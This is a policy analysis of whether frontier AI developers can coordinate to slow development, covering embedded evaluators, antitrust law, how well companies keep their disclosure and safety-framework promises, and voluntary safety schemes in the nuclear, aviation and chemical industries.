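The developers' own statements fit an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. These statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma might still make Anthropic's promise even though it would have no reason to keep it.

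Past behaviour also does not show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would have carried on, and so would developers in an assurance game who doubted that the others would stop.

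The answer probably depends on how long the delay is. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company can hope to catch up after waiting six weeks, but may not after waiting a year. A head start also becomes more valuable if models help to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. If that continues, even a short delay will set a company back further, and the payoff for rushing alone will rise from 3 towards 5.

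The number of rivals matters too. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and the benefit of waiting is lost if any one of them rushes. If they decide independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to hold back before waiting is worthwhile. A few US companies might have that much confidence in one another during a short delay, but it is difficult to see how they would have it during a long one that also had to include developers in China.

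### After "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei tried to start such a process on 12 September 2026 with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it followed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which AI company staff asked Washington to support the tools for slowing development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes his proposal as three steps of increasing ambition, beginning with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei also asked that competing developers be allowed to discuss joint limits on pace. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

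Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and its announcement led OpenAI to pledge the same. If the evaluators had real access, they could also help address insincere promises, because a company that was secretly rushing would have to hide it from people inside its own offices.

Carrying out the pledges has been slower and less impressive. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would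 fund their own work, which would avoid this conflict of interest.

The companies and their evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

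Evaluators' contact with staff also led to a dispute. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, employees who are afraid to talk to evaluators will tell them less.

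OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with staff from four organisations as "embedded assessors". In September, Altman had promised "employee-like access", which the programme did not yet fully provide. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI says that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

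The most useful result of disclosure so far may be METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit, review internal data and interview staff, and METR published a conclusion that alarmed some people in the field. Rivals and governments need this sort of information to judge whether a company is rushing.

### Two announcements in one day

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed *pre-training*, the long first stage of building a model, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work fell short. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was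 moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to research more capable successors. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a future law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay, and Amodei accepts that this will make up for part of the lost time.

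A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems should exceed human intelligence. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases that did not meet their safety standards. The companies had made these decisions separately. Neither announcement, as reported, made one company's restraint conditional on the other's, so the restraint was not yet mutual.

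Anthropic's delay is also hard to explain with either version of the game, because in both a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. The simplest explanation is that waiting six weeks did Anthropic less harm than the game assumes. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, though many things can move a share price. Anthropic may also have wanted to show that it would accept a loss, in the hope that others would follow. A delay is more convincing than a promise because a company planning to rush would be reluctant to delay. But Anthropic had warned in June that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front.

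### The legal limits on agreeing to slow down

Developers that wanted to make agreements with each other, rather than decide separately, would have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without considering the justifications. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint promise not to build or release new models closely resembles one.

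The antitrust risk depends on how the coordination is designed. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model stops work on it and tells other developers, who stop work on similar models. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead considers how antitrust law would treat them.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
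|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since nobody has agreed to anything |
| Collective agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under set conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but still serious |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | Largely disappears |

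Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if developers make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but that these same features help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected a defence based on the dangers of competition itself. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which even a sympathetic federal government cannot stop.

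Milder cooperation carries less antitrust risk, but some legal doubt remains. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter joint testing and information sharing, even where they are clearly beneficial. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information competitors may share.

Amodei proposes a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss the pace of development without the threat of a lawsuit. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have resisted the idea because it could strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose other ways to structure safety talks. The American Conservative's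 *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers and open-source models. The worry is reasonable, since a cartel that wanted to restrict supply would also cite safety, but it supports outside supervision of any agreement more than it proves that the safety concerns are invented.

Existing law offers some protection. Holland & Knight think the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers certain joint research, would only partly protect a pacing agreement. In Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)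 includes a November debate over whether cooperation on safety needs such an announcement or whether existing principles can already distinguish it from collusion. Guidance would probably be enough to protect shared tests and warnings, but it would offer less protection to an agreement to slow down because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a similar rule that would block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities.

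## Do developers keep their disclosure promises?

Warnings, shared tests and promises to slow down are useful to other companies only if developers do what they say. Their record is mixed. Nearly all of them tell the public what their models can do, and most of the leading American developers have published a safety framework. They have been less reliable about publishing safety tests on time, and several have since weakened their frameworks. Outsiders usually can't tell whether developers keep promises about conduct inside the company, such as protecting model weights from theft.

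### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

The most thorough check so far concerns the White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 signatories on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

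The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time than the others. Small gaps between companies mean little, since a single indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements.

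Four of the indicators concern information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies beyond what it publishes | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

Every company earned the first point by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members passed private information to the government through the consortium, so they did not count membership as sharing with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through the testing memoranda they signed in August 2024, though the public record may not show all confidential sharing.

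Companies sometimes gave themselves more credit than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted this as public reporting but not information sharing, which they took to mean telling others something the public did not already know. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

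All 16 companies publicly described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for publishing safety evaluations. This difference is consistent with developers disclosing most readily the facts that help sell a model.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in a table. Recalculating with Palantir at zero gives 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

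### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Suppose a company lets only 40 engineers handle its model weights and watches closely for theft, but publishes nothing about these measures because a description would help a thief. It would score zero on security even if it had done everything it promised. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that companies may also not be authorized to reveal what they have told a government or a rival.

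Public reporting is the exception because companies promised to publish, so a company that published nothing about a covered model probably broke its promise. Which models were covered depends on when the company signed. The eight companies that joined in September 2023 accepted wording that covered models more powerful than their own best model, rather than the industry's, so a new model could be covered even if it was less powerful than OpenAI's.

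A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers relied on the company's own documents. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got their points automatically because they made no models that produce either. A company may also have done what it promised only because it already planned to. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report after six months on what they did about each commitment, which would help to show whether signing had changed anything.

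The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for everyone else. Other differences between the groups could explain most of that gap. All six members had signed the commitments in July 2023, in the first group of seven, and Wang and colleagues think that group's business practices probably suited the commitments better from the start. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write and publish documents. Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only about seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Belonging to a forum that shares risk information was itself one of the indicators, but it accounts for only about three points of the 34-point gap. The Forum's technical guidance may also have helped its members, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

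### More recent scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence on nine companies, up to 3 June 2026. Institute staff collected public documents, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey, and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against an absolute standard instead of ranking them, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The table gives the grades for the two areas closest to disclosure.

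| Company | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No |
| xAI | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey also had the four lowest overall scores. This fits the theory that firms with bad news keep quiet, but answering the survey also affects a company's score, because it gives the graders more evidence and the index counts participation as openness.

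The information-sharing grade is a rough measure of whether companies keep their promises, because it includes several things they never promised. Companies could gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The experts also considered lobbying on AI laws, so a developer could publish every document it had promised and still lose marks for opposing a bill. The Institute itself campaigns on these issues.

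The evidence behind the grades is often more useful than the grades. OpenAI, for example, reported in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Anthropic had written procedures for telling the authorities, which it drew up to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI broke no promise, since neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments require such procedures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly kept their promise to answer the OECD's questionnaire, and the Future of Life Institute credits all three with substantive answers.

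*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they reveal about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in method. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. They also had to gather the evidence themselves for six companies, among them Anthropic and Mistral, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher. But the added companies don't account for the lower scores of established ones, and some firms did stop publishing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing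 power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025.

The two studies rank the same companies very differently. IBM scored a middling 53 per cent on the White House commitments but 95 out of 100 for transparency, the highest score in the index's history. The five Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored were all near the top on the White House commitments but in the middle for transparency. The studies cover different questions, and much of the transparency index concerns training data, computing power and how people use a model, about which the developers had promised little. Differences between researchers are an unlikely explanation, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see no reward for an excellent one.

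### Google's late report

A developer can break a disclosure promise by publishing a report too late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing its safety test results, then published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had checked the model. It had earlier said the card was missing because the March version was experimental.

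The company can reasonably argue that it didn't break the wording of its promises, since neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reports on individual models. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence, because the public could use it and the label doesn't remove any risk. If the label were enough, any developer could postpone its safety report indefinitely by keeping the label on.

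Google had a fairly good record before this delay. Wang and colleagues gave it six of the seven points for public reporting up to the end of 2024, including the one for safety evaluations. The delay therefore shows that a vague promise does little to bind even a company that usually reports. If Google had promised to publish the system card on the day of release, the delay would clearly have broken that promise.

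### Frameworks that never appeared

Developers that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, two of the signatories in its index, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), had still not published one by June 2026.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues reported in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that 12 companies had published a framework by May 2025. CSIS counts 20 signatories, so at least eight had not published one, even if all 12 companies that had were signatories. Those that signed late may have expected more time.

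Neither Mistral nor Z.ai appears to have given a public reason. Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey. Z.ai did, but the expert panel criticised it for leaving safety to government guidance. That position is easier to understand for a company in China, where security assessments are mandatory, than it would be for Mistral. However, Z.ai already knew about Chinese regulation when it signed.

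The two companies seem to have suffered very little for missing the deadline. On safety frameworks, Mistral received the same F as DeepSeek, and Z.ai received the same D- as Alibaba Cloud. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud had signed. The experts were grading safety practice, so they had no particular reason to grade a company lower for breaking a promise than for never making one. But a company could reasonably conclude from the grades that it can get good publicity by signing at a summit and then publish nothing.

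### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, well before anyone had promised to publish one. The company promised to delay potentially dangerous development if its safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a new version that dropped this commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

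Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape the law, but it said only some of this had happened. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer if the others carried on.

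Kaplan's argument is sound but incomplete. Rivals were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to hold back matters most when holding back puts a company at a disadvantage. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions, and that dropping it makes future agreements between developers and with governments harder. He also credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that companies do better to set themselves ambitious goals.

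Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what kind of promise it was. The company had always been able to amend its policy, and there is no public evidence that it violated the earlier version while it was in force, so a lawyer would probably find no breach. But someone who joined or supported the company because of the pledge could fairly feel misled, since a pledge that its author can withdraw at will is closer to a statement of present intentions than to a promise.

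Under its new policy, Anthropic promises less restraint but more disclosure. Anthropic (2026) said that the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that these reports let Anthropic warn that the whole industry's risk is too high even while it continues. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk rivals have already created, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic also considers the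 report significantly redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

So far Anthropic has produced the documents it promised. It published a Risk Report in August 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty scheme. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had done so. This is the company's own assessment, but readers can at least compare it with the original target.

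The commitments are still changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review. thezvi reads the policy as a plan of action that Anthropic can revise whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgement. That reading seems fair, although a company can also do more than it has promised. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next models even though no policy required it to.

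According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The panel singled out Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks generally. This may be harsh, since OpenAI had ten months earlier reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but Anthropic was retreating from the firmest promise.

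### Checking from the inside

Outsiders can easily see when a report is late or a framework is missing, but it is much harder for them to know whether a developer follows its framework internally. Anthropic said in the Institute's survey that it had fully implemented most of its framework, but outsiders have little way to verify this.

A compliance review would test such a claim. As Homewood and colleagues describe it, an independent party compares what a company does with what its own framework requires. They distinguish this from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk.

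Six kinds of organisation could review whether developers keep their promises, but none has every skill the job needs. The Big Four accounting firms know how to conduct reviews and keep secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have deep technical knowledge but no experience of compliance reviews. Consultants, AI audit firms, security firms and law firms also have gaps. The obvious answer is to combine an accounting firm with AI specialists, though this costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

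A reviewer's findings depend mostly on what the company lets it see. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to make decisions. Internal reports and approval emails show whether anyone followed the procedure on a particular occasion. A reviewer can learn whether people take the procedure seriously by interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings, and can check the technical claims directly by examining test results and system logs. Each step gives a more reliable answer but exposes more secrets. As an example of this risk, Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to access Capital One's banking data.

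The reviewer also has to turn vague promises into something it can check. If a framework requires the company to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model, the reviewer could ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether the company reconsiders the threats every quarter, and whether staff meet after each release to discuss what has changed. This doesn't work for a clause such as Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may" consult outside experts, because the company complies whether or not it consults them. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation.

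They set out three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
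| What governments and other key parties learn | Nothing more | A summary | Detailed results |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be of little use to outsiders, because a company could fail the review, truthfully announce that it had taken place, and release its next model on schedule. This version could still help the company's board, and Homewood and colleagues think it is a realistic way to start. But a developer that wanted the public to trust its framework would at least need to publish the overall result and let the reviewer confirm the wording.

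Even a thorough review can go wrong. Any auditor can have conflicts of interest, and employees may hold back if they think a bad result will delay a product and lower the value of their shares. Reviewers also measure conduct against the policy in force. They would have had no framework to examine at Mistral and would not have marked Anthropic down for dropping its pause pledge, since a company that changes a rule before breaking it remains compliant. To catch a weakened promise, reviewers would need to compare successive versions of the policy and report what the company removed.

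By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Neither appears to have published a result. A confidential review may have taken place, but it would not have reassured outsiders.

Anthropic has opened its risk assessment to outsiders. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has worked on several reviews of the company's Risk Reports over the past year, and in October a METR team began receiving much the same access as employees. METR will publish its results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture are also working as evaluators. These reviews come closer to testing whether Anthropic's safety argument is adequate than whether the company follows its own rules, and the adequacy of the argument is arguably more important to the public.

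Early results suggest that outside reviews can produce real criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing with its conclusion that the risk was low. A company writing its own assessment would have had little reason to publish that criticism.

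## What have voluntary schemes in other industries achieved?

Outside reviews of AI developers are too new to have much of a record, but other industries have run voluntary safety schemes for decades, with widely varying results. American nuclear operators inspect one another, which seems to have improved how they run their plants. Pilots submit thousands of safety reports a month, many about their own mistakes. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct that probably didn't reduce their pollution, though it may have reduced their accidents. Governments exchange yearly declarations about biological research, but nobody verifies them.

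### Nuclear operators inspect one another

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No law required them to, but an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote the institute's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

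INPO inspects plants using teams that include staff lent by other operators. If a team finds a serious gap, INPO documents it and its causes, then works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also writes reports on events at single plants and across the industry, with recommendations for other plants.

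INPO's findings are confidential, but bad ones have consequences. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades and pressure from the industry among the reasons it works. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that chief executives attend a closed session every year where they see the plants ranked from best to worst. According to slides by Wallace, ratings also affect insurance, INPO can take a problem to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. The blogger Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators in effect insure one another, so each has money at stake in the others' safety.

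INPO has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Such disclosures were rare, but an operator that ignored INPO knew that its assessment might go to the NRC, which could shut it down.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) treats INPO as a surprising success. A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Place, who works for INPO, told E&E News that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so operators also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice.

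It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a scheme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. The accident would also have prompted some changes even without INPO. Still, Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, credit the institute's thorough monitoring and strong incentives, which seems the most likely explanation. Inspectors see the plant itself, and a poor result costs the owner money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of other chief executives.

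### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed after United Airlines had reported an incident that foreshadowed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, said it had not known what to do with the information, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA then tried running a reporting programme itself for about a year, with little result. In 1976 it arranged for NASA, the space agency, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

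The FAA also gives limited immunity from its penalties to people who report. Among other conditions, the person must send the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years, according to a NASA briefing (2017).

Suppose a pilot briefly flies at the wrong altitude and nobody seems to notice. She would do best to keep quiet if NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System didn't exist, but reporting to it takes a few minutes and may save her from a penalty if the FAA finds out later. NASA removes identifying details before it releases a report, so her name doesn't appear in the public database.

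People have used the system heavily. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 7,858 a month in 2017, with a total of 1,526,728 by the end of that year. About 42 per cent of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA, so immunity can't be the only attraction. Trust in NASA probably matters too. NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, reported that Linda Connell, then the system's director, said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports.

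By 2017, NASA had issued more than 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 230 reports. Connell also credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of a flight, such as take-off and landing. The alerts and the rule are better evidence of usefulness than the volume of reports, which could rise because flying became more dangerous or because more people chose to report. These figures don't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

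Success has also strained the system. Connell told InvestigateWest that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. About 10 part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but only 20 per cent of reports were fully processed. Full processing includes contacting the person who filed the report and publishing a summary.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

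The programme's codes contain more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

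King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the emissions reports that US plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

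Members had started out dirtier than other companies in their sectors, and they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about two. In a stricter test, which compares each company with itself over time, the members' lag behind their sectors was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during the period, so the test had little data to draw on. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

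Researchers suspect that some companies used Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, as a "smoke screen". When clean and polluting firms both belong, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart, so the polluters face less pressure to improve.

Later researchers questioned the comparison because companies choose whether to join. A firm that expects trouble cutting its pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this partly by looking at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more likely to join but shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The paper found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared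 with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of average reductions.

But the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

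Companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution, because an explosion makes the news and hurts other companies too. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how other chemical firms' share prices moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, other firms in the same line of business lost about 0.3 per cent of their value after an average accident. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then fell to almost nothing. This drop came from accidents at member companies, which investors no longer treated as such bad news for other firms, and non-members benefited as much as members.

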